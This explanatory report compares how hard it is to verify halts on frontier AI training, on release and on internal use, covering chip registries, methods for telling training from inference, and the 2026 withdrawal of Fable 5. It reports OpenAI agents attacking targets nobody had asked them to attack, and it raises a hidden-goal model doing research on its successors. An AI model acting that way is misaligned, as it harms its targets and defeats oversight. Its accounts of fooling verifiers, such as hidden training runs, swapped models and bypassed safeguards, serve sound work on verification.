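# Why halts on AI training are harder to verify than halts on deployment

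## What each kind of halt stops, and what it means to verify one

A halt on AI is a rule or promise that AI companies will stop some part of their work for a period. Proposed halts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a small number of companies build in data centres full of specialised chips. A training halt forbids making new models above some size. A release halt, also called a deployment-only pause, lets companies keep making models but forbids them to offer those models to anyone outside the company. Either could be a law, a treaty or a company's own pledge, and in every case outsiders must be able to tell whether the work has stopped.

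How hard a halt is to verify depends on which work it stops. A model passes through several stages between its first training run and its public release, and outsiders can see far more of some stages than of others.

### From the first training run to public release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Pretraining sets the weights by processing a huge body of general data, mostly text, on thousands of chips for weeks or months. An outsider can see the building and, from satellite pictures, its rough scale. Other sources may give an approximate idea of the hardware inside, but the outsider can't see what it is computing. A site that trains a forbidden model can therefore look the same in satellite pictures as one that answers customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*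 (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) attributes this difficulty to the chips, which can run many different computations for many different purposes.

Post-training changes the weights further. Engineers fine-tune the model on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well. Post-training uses the same kinds of chips and buildings as pretraining, and outsiders see no additional sign of it. Reinforcement learning also makes the model produce a great deal of output, which is one reason people dispute what counts as training.

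Once a model works, the company can use it internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees may get a version without the usual refusals, and the system may have permission to change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. None of this has to be visible outside the company. Much of the paper's evidence on internal use comes from public remarks by chief executives, and outsiders usually know only what the company chose to tell them.

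Releasing a model, unlike training one, is visible to outsiders. The company announces a product, sets a price and lets the public use it, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Kwon and Casper list market entry, user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors as signals of a release. A regulator can check whether a company is selling a new model by opening an account.

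The stages overlap in practice. A company trains its next model while it sells the last one, and may keep fine-tuning the versions its own staff use, so one data centre can host all of these activities at once. A training halt stops only some of them. Existing models stay on sale and staff keep using them, so the chips stay busy. A release halt stops only the last step, so the company may still train a stronger model, refine it and use it for its own research, as long as no outsider gets access.

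A halt can also stop training and internal use while sales continue, which is nearly the reverse of a release halt. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, suggests a temporary pause of this kind, in which companies would have to use all their computing power to answer outside customers' requests.

### What the chips do in training and in use

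Whether an outsider can tell training from use by measuring chips depends on how the two computations differ, so the mechanics matter.

Training repeats one step a great many times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers to produce predictions. The program then compares the predictions with the real text and calculates an error. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, then adjusts the weights, and the next batch begins. When many chips share the work, they have to combine their gradients before the update, so they go through each step roughly in sync.

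The backward pass is the expensive part. In a typical layer the forward pass needs one large matrix multiplication, while the backward pass needs two, one for the gradient that travels on to the layer below and one for the gradient of the layer's own weights. Hence the standard approximation in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026): a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. The same paper's formula for a forward pass comes to roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), as long as the text is not very long. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight per token, and

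total training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the weights unchanged. It has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the user's whole prompt in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they read the model's weights and a growing store of intermediate results from memory, so the arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for data.

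These differences show up in electricity use. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sampled the power draw of individual chips ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 runs in which a model served requests. In training, each forward pass produced a short stretch of high power, and each backward pass produced a longer, more uneven one. Each time the program saved a copy of the model, computation largely paused and power fell to a plateau near the baseline. Serving produced repeated swings between prefill and decode, without those regular deep drops. The runs were tiny by frontier standards, with most fine-tuning runs using four chips, and nobody was trying to disguise the workloads.

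The contrast may also fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that current methods can tell training from inference, but only while their computational signatures remain distinct. It adds that as companies get more capability out of inference and fine-tuning, the line between training and inference may no longer be a useful basis for rules.

### FLOP, H100-equivalents and thresholds

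A training halt needs a size threshold, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By the formula above, a model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and allows it to be expressed in either unit.

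Chips differ in speed, so policy writers convert them into a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from a non-profit that favours a worldwide halt, defines one H100-equivalent as the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. That is 989 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format, so 10^26 FLOP would take about 28 million chip-hours at full speed. Real runs fall well short of that speed. At half speed, 100,000 such chips would need a little over three weeks and 10,000 chips nearly eight months.

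The United States had a training threshold of 10^26 operations for just under fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a model counted as large if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a single-site cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The order did not forbid training runs of this size. Another order revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025).

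Scher and colleagues would set the threshold much lower, banning new runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring from 10^22. The 10^22 threshold would cover a lot of ordinary research, and the ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, which would take two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP.

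Any such threshold is difficult to verify because it applies to a total, such as 10^24 FLOP on one model, that no single chip records. The verifier has to work out which operations, on which chips and over how many weeks, belonged to the same training run.

### Verifier and operator

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The party that checks is the verifier, and the party that runs the chips is the operator. Harack and colleagues call the operator the Prover because it also has an interest in showing that it has complied.

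Verifying a halt is hard mainly when the operator cheats and knows what the verifier will look for, and the difficulty depends on who the operator is. Scher and Thiergart have in mind states with billions of dollars to spend on evading detection. Against such opponents they want mechanisms that make a violation many times harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. A company under its own government's law is a weaker opponent, because its employees might talk and its managers might go to prison. The AI Futures Project thinks that with harsh enough penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to check how a company divides its computing.

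A verifier can miss a violation, by passing a forbidden activity as lawful, or raise a false alarm, by mistaking a lawful activity for a forbidden one. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, a test that sorts 10,000 computing jobs a day and mistakes one lawful job in a hundred for training would raise about a hundred false alarms daily, and inspectors would soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job might cut that to one a day, but it would also make it easier for a disguised training run to pass. Clearing up a false alarm also means opening code, data or customer records that the operator has good reasons to keep private. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff.

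They also point out that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one, or that no team in the country is working on it, would take a large amount of evidence and still leave some doubt. One way verifiers get around this is to start with what the operator declares and search for omissions. They can also rely on the limited supply of chips, since the more computing an operator can account for, the less remains for anything secret.

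### The claim, and the word it turns on

Verifying either halt means showing that something did not happen, so the difficulty of proving an absence does not by itself make a training halt harder to verify. A public release has to be visible to outsiders. A company can hide a training run and still end up with a trained model, and the run uses the same chips, in the same buildings, as the inference that a training halt permits. The claim under test is that these facts make a training halt harder to verify than a release halt. One obvious gap in the claim is that a company could break a release halt by quietly selling the model to a single trusted customer, and the sale might never become public.

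The claim also assumes that the verifier is an outsider, and it weakens as the verifier gains access to the laboratory. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working on site beside a laboratory's staff, with read-only access to its logs and messages, could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Harack and colleagues prefer rules on how companies create models to rules on how people use them, because they expect agreements about the sources of power to be more robust and easier to verify. Yet they judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify rules on data-centre computing between states, though five years of serious effort might change that. Training may still be the better thing to control, even if it is harder to observe.

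So far, "deployment" has meant release. Many writers, including Kwon and Casper, use the word more broadly, and laws differ on whether it includes internal use. If an order to halt deployment also covers internal use, it is no longer easier to verify than a halt on training. The verifier would again have to know what happens inside the company, and instruments that separate training from inference would not help much, since answering an employee's question and answering a customer's are both inference. To address this problem in its own proposal, the AI Futures Project would prefer to place auditors inside companies, with access like that of privileged employees, to confirm that computing declared as customer service really serves customers.

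| Activity | What the chips do | What reaches an outsider without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Training steps on general data, on thousands of chips for weeks or months | The building and its rough scale, but not the computation |
| Post-training | Further training steps, often mixed with inference | Nothing that sets it apart from pretraining |
| Internal use | Inference for staff and the company's own software | Nothing, unless the company or an employee discloses it |
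| Public release | Inference for customers, or none by the company if it only publishes the weights | The offer itself, users' reports, independent tests and press coverage |

People disagree about what a government should halt. Some would halt release, because it happens in public. Others would halt training, because large runs need many chips, which a verifier can physically count. A third group would regulate internal use, because a company can use its strongest models internally without any outsider knowing they exist.

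## The case for halting deployment because release is public

Supporters of halting deployment point out that a company earns money from a model by letting the public use it, so an inspector can use it too. Checking whether a withdrawn model still responds to queries costs a few dollars and reveals none of the secrets that an inspection of training might.

So few companies sell frontier models that a government can write to each chief executive by name. Product law also gives officials a familiar point at which to step in, because makers of aircraft and medicines already have to seek approval from regulators before they sell. Nobody has to contact a regulator to train a model. A release halt is also easy to undo, because the company keeps the weights and can switch the service back on once the government lifts it.

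### Amodei's proposal for a power to block release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, asked for a standing power of this kind. He argued that a frontier model, like an aircraft, should have to pass technical tests, and that the government should block or reverse its release if it fails. Testing would be compulsory above a compute threshold. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would look for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a model only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

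The proposal would leave companies free to train, which suits a company in Anthropic's position. It also depends on measuring training compute, since a regulator can't tell from a finished model whether it crossed the compute threshold. Blocking release would do little about loss of control or automated research, since both can arise from internal use. Amodei accepts that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI systems come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

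### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

That same month, the US government stopped a release without any such law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The two share one model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers bypassed those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

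At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before the company exported either model or transferred it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, the letter treated access through an API, the interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model, as a release of the model itself. The legal definition of a foreign person leaves out citizens and lawful residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

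Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, though its older models stayed on sale. Outsiders could see the effect directly. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* included a picture of the company's desktop app listing Fable 5 as not available.

The company's obligations were harder to see. The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out. Until Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, the public had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of the letter's scope.

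The withdrawal was easy to check mainly because Anthropic went further than the letter demanded and cut off American users as well as foreign ones. If it had been able to sort its customers and had kept serving Americans, an American inspector's account would have worked whether or not the company was complying. A foreign tester might have caught careless screening, but testers cannot see other customers' nationalities, so only the company's identity records could have shown that no foreign person was using the models.

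The letter restricted internal use only by nationality. It did not cover staff who were citizens or lawful residents, so they could keep using both models for any purpose, including AI research. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that all customers would lose access but did not say whether American staff had kept it. Outsiders also could not check that the foreign staff had lost it.

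The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

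A release halt can evidently begin within hours and end within weeks, but the legal basis for this one was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible, but the Harvard Law Review essay called the government's likely reading "a considerable stretch", because a user who sends a prompt never receives the model's weights or code. Product law applies to sales, but export law is an awkward substitute for a statute on AI releases.

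Italy had already shown that a government could get a chatbot withdrawn. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. Anyone could confirm the block by visiting the site from an Italian connection, although Italians could get round it with a VPN.

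### Release to selected partners

Some releases never reach the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software for flaws. In early June it was adding about 150 more, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Later that month OpenAI first launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to delay a broad rollout.

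A halt on all outside access would forbid programmes like these, but a regulator would struggle to find one that the company did not disclose. Such a programme would have no price list or public sign-up page, and an inspector's ordinary account would not reveal it. The partial return of Mythos 5 raised the same problem. Anthropic did not say how many organisations had regained access, though Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relayed a report of more than 100. Someone who found Mythos 5 closed to new customers could not tell whether an organisation outside the approved list was using it.

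Large programmes are harder to hide, because 200 organisations employ many people who might talk. A single partner bound by a confidentiality agreement could probably keep a deployment secret for as long as a halt lasted.

### A forbidden model under a permitted name

A company could also withdraw a model from its price list and use it to answer requests for an older, permitted one. Customers might notice better answers, but the product page would look the same. Even now, the name on a service doesn't always identify the model that answers. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8, although it tells the user.

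Researchers have mostly studied the opposite deception, in which a provider bills for an expensive model and serves a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared ways of detecting it, including when providers swap models on random requests or try to evade benchmark tests. The same methods could in principle detect a stronger model served under a weaker one's name, because they look for answers the named model would be unlikely to write.

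Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test of this kind. The auditor sees only the text that a service returns, but holds the weights of the model that the service claims to run. The auditor runs that model over each response and calculates how surprising it finds every token. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token, so an unlikely word scores high. Each response then gets a single score:

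z = (total surprisal − expected total surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

If the claimed model wrote the response, z should usually be near zero. But honest providers choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. A change of setting shifts the scores of the whole batch, while a substitute model adds individual responses whose scores stay unusual at any temperature. So the method finds the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, then counts the responses with z above 3. It flags the service if the count exceeds a limit that honest settings rarely pass. This limit ranged from 5 to 8 in a batch of 200.

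The researchers collected 143,955 responses from real services. They used 26 honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and simulated dishonest ones by mixing in answers from six other models. The test caught at least 69% of dishonest batches in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, with 200 requests and about one answer in ten replaced. The highest false-alarm rate among the 26 honest services was 6.9% of audits. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one chip.

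Those are good results for such a cheap test, but the failures matter more for a release halt. One substitute, Qwen3.6-27B, was the previous release of a model under test. When the researchers took long answers from its developer's own platform, the test caught at most 7% of dishonest batches, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A withdrawn model and its permitted predecessor may be similarly close. Replacing every answer would leave more evidence, but the experiment never replaced more than a quarter. The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own hidden instructions to each request. It did so in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so a company could be flagged without changing its model.

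A regulator would also need the model's weights. The weights of Qwen and Gemma are public, but Anthropic and OpenAI keep those of their leading models secret. To run the test on a closed model, the regulator would have to get the permitted model from the company under inspection and make sure it was the right one. The regulator could instead record thousands of answers before the halt and compare later answers with them, but then ordinary updates would look suspicious too.

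Buyers' reports can also be wrong about which model is being sold. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers who offer closed models in places where the developers do not sell them. They sent carefully chosen questions to 24 of the resellers' endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this identity check. Even a clear match to a different model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it. During a halt, a reseller advertising the forbidden model might have borrowed a partner's access, or might be selling a different model under its name. A regulator would have to find out which before accusing the developer.

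### Published weights

All these checks depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable chips can run the model and pass copies on, and the developer can't shut those copies down. A regulator can verify that the company has removed the files from its own site, but can't confirm that the other copies are gone. A halt on release therefore has to take effect before the weights are published.

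This weakens the argument that a government need only deal with a few companies. Around the week of the June order, two Chinese developers published models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls them comparable but concedes that they do not prove parity with Mythos. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result, tested several weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that Kimi K2.7 could identify them too. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) estimates that open models are probably less than a year behind the frontier, so a ban would cause a short delay at best. A government could verify that every company under its orders had complied fully while users switched to a downloaded model with much the same abilities.

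### What a regulator can confirm from outside

A regulator can easily confirm that a named model is no longer on public sale. Inspectors would open ordinary accounts in several countries and keep trying the developer's app, its API and the cloud platforms that resell its models, which for Fable 5 included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. They could also confirm that the company had not openly published the weights. If they had a trustworthy copy of the permitted model, they could gather useful but fallible evidence that the model offered under that name was still the same one.

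The regulator has to trust the company about who its private partners are, how it sorts customers by nationality, and what its own staff run. Penalties for false statements would help, as would requiring partners to report their access. The June withdrawal was close to the best case for a verifier because one company withdrew two named products and announced the shutdown itself. A company that meant to cheat would stop public sales just as promptly and keep serving a few customers in private. To rule that out, the regulator would need customer records and server logs, which it would have to get from the company.

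## The case for halting training because large runs need many chips

A company can cheat on a release halt because it already has the model. Supporters of a training halt want to stop the model from being trained, since nobody can steal, misuse or secretly run a model that doesn't exist.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that governments have to halt training before anyone creates a dangerous model. They think the job would be much harder once one exists, because inspectors would then have to control what people do with it as well as what companies train. Inspectors looking for training have to recognise one kind of computation, whereas checking whether an existing model is doing dangerous work, such as AI research, requires knowing what people ask it to do.

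Some advocates of a halt would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting computing instead. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares further development to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see where it is.

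The practical argument for halting training is that frontier runs need thousands of specialised chips. These are expensive physical objects that officials can count, whereas software and ideas are much harder to track.

### Few companies can make the chips

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic. It also dominates the packaging step that joins logic to memory, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, no alternative comes close in scale or in the share of chips that work. Three firms make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

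Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and they think two or three plants probably run the process used to make most AI chips. Scher has suggested that all the logic dies for these chips come from about three sites, though he called this speculative.

With so few factories, inspectors could record every new chip as it leaves and follow it through testing and packaging to a data centre. They could tell AI chips from phone chips by the AI chips' large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. If a factory refused inspection, governments could stop its production. But China's chip industry is growing, so the plan needs inspectors in Chinese factories too.

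Factory inspections do not cover chips that companies have already sold. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* relays an estimate from the AI Futures Project that the American and Chinese governments could track down 98.5% of these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. They would probably be scattered among many owners, which would make them less useful for a single large run.

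Even a perfect chip register would only list where the chips are, so verifying a training halt also requires some way to check what they are being used for.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is the fullest plan for a worldwide halt on training. It would put an Executive Council in charge, which could act only by unanimous agreement. The United States and China would be the first members, and other countries might join later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how operators used them and decide which research to restrict. Its director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The United States and China would also keep gathering their own intelligence, since neither is likely to trust a shared body completely.

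Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices) and place it in a declared facility. It would then submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body had certified their destruction, so that operators couldn't report working chips as broken and keep using them.

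Only one of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would gather chips into monitored facilities. Private owners would keep their property. A large data centre could stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation would give inspectors fewer places to watch and make it easier for other countries to disable the chips if a government kept breaking the agreement.

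Counting chips helps only while training a dangerous model takes many of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods.

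In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while its research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that a six-week delay of this kind would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which illustrates how much depends on research. The group thinks the model it used for this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

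A research ban is much harder to check than a register of chips, and Scher called it one of the plan's weak points. The draft relies on few people having the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. As well as registering chips, the plan would have inspectors interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

### Continuous on-site verification under Article VII

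Under Article VII of the draft, operators of declared facilities would accept continuous checks on all their chip use, with methods chosen by the technical body. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could monitor the hardware, while instruments measured its power, heat and network traffic. Operators might also have to declare what they ran, and the technical body would rerun some of those jobs to see whether the results matched. In time, chips might report their own activity and let the Executive Council switch them off remotely.

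The article would also let the technical body restrict the hardware so that large training runs became impractical. In one version Scher described, groups of perhaps 64 chips have only slow connections to other groups. Each group could still be used to serve users, because inference needs little communication between groups, but combining gradients across groups would become very inefficient. Better methods of training over slow networks would weaken the restriction.

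Governments already keep inspectors inside private facilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. But seals work on nuclear material because anyone who diverts the material has to move it. An operator can misuse a chip without moving it, so the inspectors' hardest task at a data centre, detecting that misuse, has no close equivalent in guarding uranium.

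The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites than at other sites. Governments would probably refuse to sign without this concession, but a government that wanted to hide a training run would choose one of these sites.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" five months before MIRI published its draft. This plan is also meant to act before a dangerous model exists, but it relies more on the chips to enforce the rules. A chip might block computing beyond a set amount, or stop working when its licence expires. Chip registries, identity checks on buyers, export controls and production quotas would support these locks.

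Locks of this kind could block a forbidden run before it started, and inspectors would have less to interpret. The Pause Button paper concedes that some of the hardware isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think developing versions that could resist a capable state would take two to five years, plus more time to build new chips or retrofit old ones. That is why their own plan starts with inspectors on site. The Pause Button paper also offers little against chips that owners have already hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* lists eight kinds of measure for finding hidden chips and credits the paper with none of them.

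### Why a partial halt is the hard case

If a government ordered every AI chip switched off, compliance would be simple to check once the chips were in known facilities. The operator could cut the power to a whole site from a single point, and an inspector could confirm it with a meter. The inspector wouldn't need to see any code, customer data or model weights, so the inspection would expose few of the operator's secrets. False alarms would be rare, because there is no innocent explanation for racks drawing much power when they are supposed to be off.

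Few governments would agree to shut these chips off, since that would end every AI service that runs on them. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, and it treats supervised use of chips as a reward for joining. The chips therefore stay on, and inspectors have to show that chips capable of training are only doing inference.

Suppose a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents serves the public, and its operator secretly diverts 5% of them to training. At half speed, those 5,000 chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under five days. The other 95,000 would keep serving customers, and measurements of the whole building might hardly change. If the whole site were supposed to be shut down, the same 5,000 chips would be the only ones drawing power.

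Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that its methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must power down the hardware, and inspectors or approved instruments must keep confirming that it stays off. A training halt can therefore still be verified with poor instruments, but it is more expensive because nobody can use the chips that inspectors can't check. That could be a lot of chips at first, since Scher and colleagues think current technology would probably leave a choice between permanent on-site monitoring and switching the hardware off.

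The fallback also requires someone to order the data centres to power down. Under the agreement as drafted, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could seemingly block such an order for its own data centres. The other country could respond with sanctions or leave the agreement, but it still wouldn't know what the chips were doing.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would also begin with a partial halt. According to one *Executive summary* of the plan, all new training would stop for a time, probably under a system that verifies that declared data centres only run inference. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the price of each new data centre. That would be far cheaper than leaving chips idle.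 But the estimate is only useful if the equipment works against an operator trying to fool it, and in August 2025 Scher described the research as early-stage, with no settled approach.

### Amodei's objection and the replies

Many people in the industry reject a training halt altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He still favors a slower pace. In September, he had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies keep training but take longer to make their models safe, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

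His company had explained in June why it thought a pause would be hard to verify. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes its warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company also pointed out that the inspections and trust behind missile treaties took decades to build, and that any developer who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would consider a slowdown credible only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms and could check on one another.

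Supporters of a halt accept many of the objections to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so their plan includes China from the start. They also admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they consider the alternative worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

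They disagree with Amodei most about whether anyone could control such a system. If a careful company could, it matters a great deal who gets there first, and a pause risks giving China the lead. But the lead would be worth little if nobody could, because the system would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. Inspections can't settle that question, but they could reduce the fear of being overtaken, since a government that can see what its rival's chips are doing has less reason to keep racing. The worry about authoritarian states therefore depends partly on how well verification works.

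Lifland answers Amodei by proposing that the United States first pause AI research and development, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar plan for a single company, which would stop training, then resume if its pause did not lead others to stop. Both plans require someone to judge what rivals are doing from incomplete evidence, and Irving points out that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

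Amodei's position also depends on controlling chips. His September plan would keep American export controls on China while the two countries tried to cooperate on safety, and those controls work because so few firms can make the hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. How long the lead would allow those precautions to last is still disputed. Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown, which is much longer than the American lead.

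The AI Futures Project also warns, in the *Executive summary* of Plan A, that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a covert project would be more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasted.

### Models that already exist

A training halt works best if it begins before anyone has trained a dangerous model, and that condition may no longer hold. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Thirteen months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

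A training halt now would leave such models running. By MIRI's reasoning, inspectors would then have to control inference as well as training, and check what companies were using their models for. Scher and colleagues don't know how hard that would be, and they warn that it might become impossible as models improve.

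## The case for regulating internal use

Under either halt, a company can keep using its existing models for AI research, which could make its next training run cheaper or better. Some researchers therefore think both halts fail to cover the most important activity, a company using its newest model to build the next one. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

### Why internal use comes first

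Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, made an early and detailed case for regulating internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the fact that an AI company has its most advanced systems before anyone else does. AI researchers are the company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so it has a strong reason to use a capable new model for AI research. If the model speeds up that research, the next model arrives sooner and the leading company moves further ahead. It may then release less to protect its lead. Stix and colleagues expected that some systems might never be used outside the company.

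Advocates of regulating internal use especially worry about two dangers that a halt on releases would not prevent. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could do research on its successors before anyone noticed. A company could also gain enough economic and political power, out of public view, to threaten democratic government.

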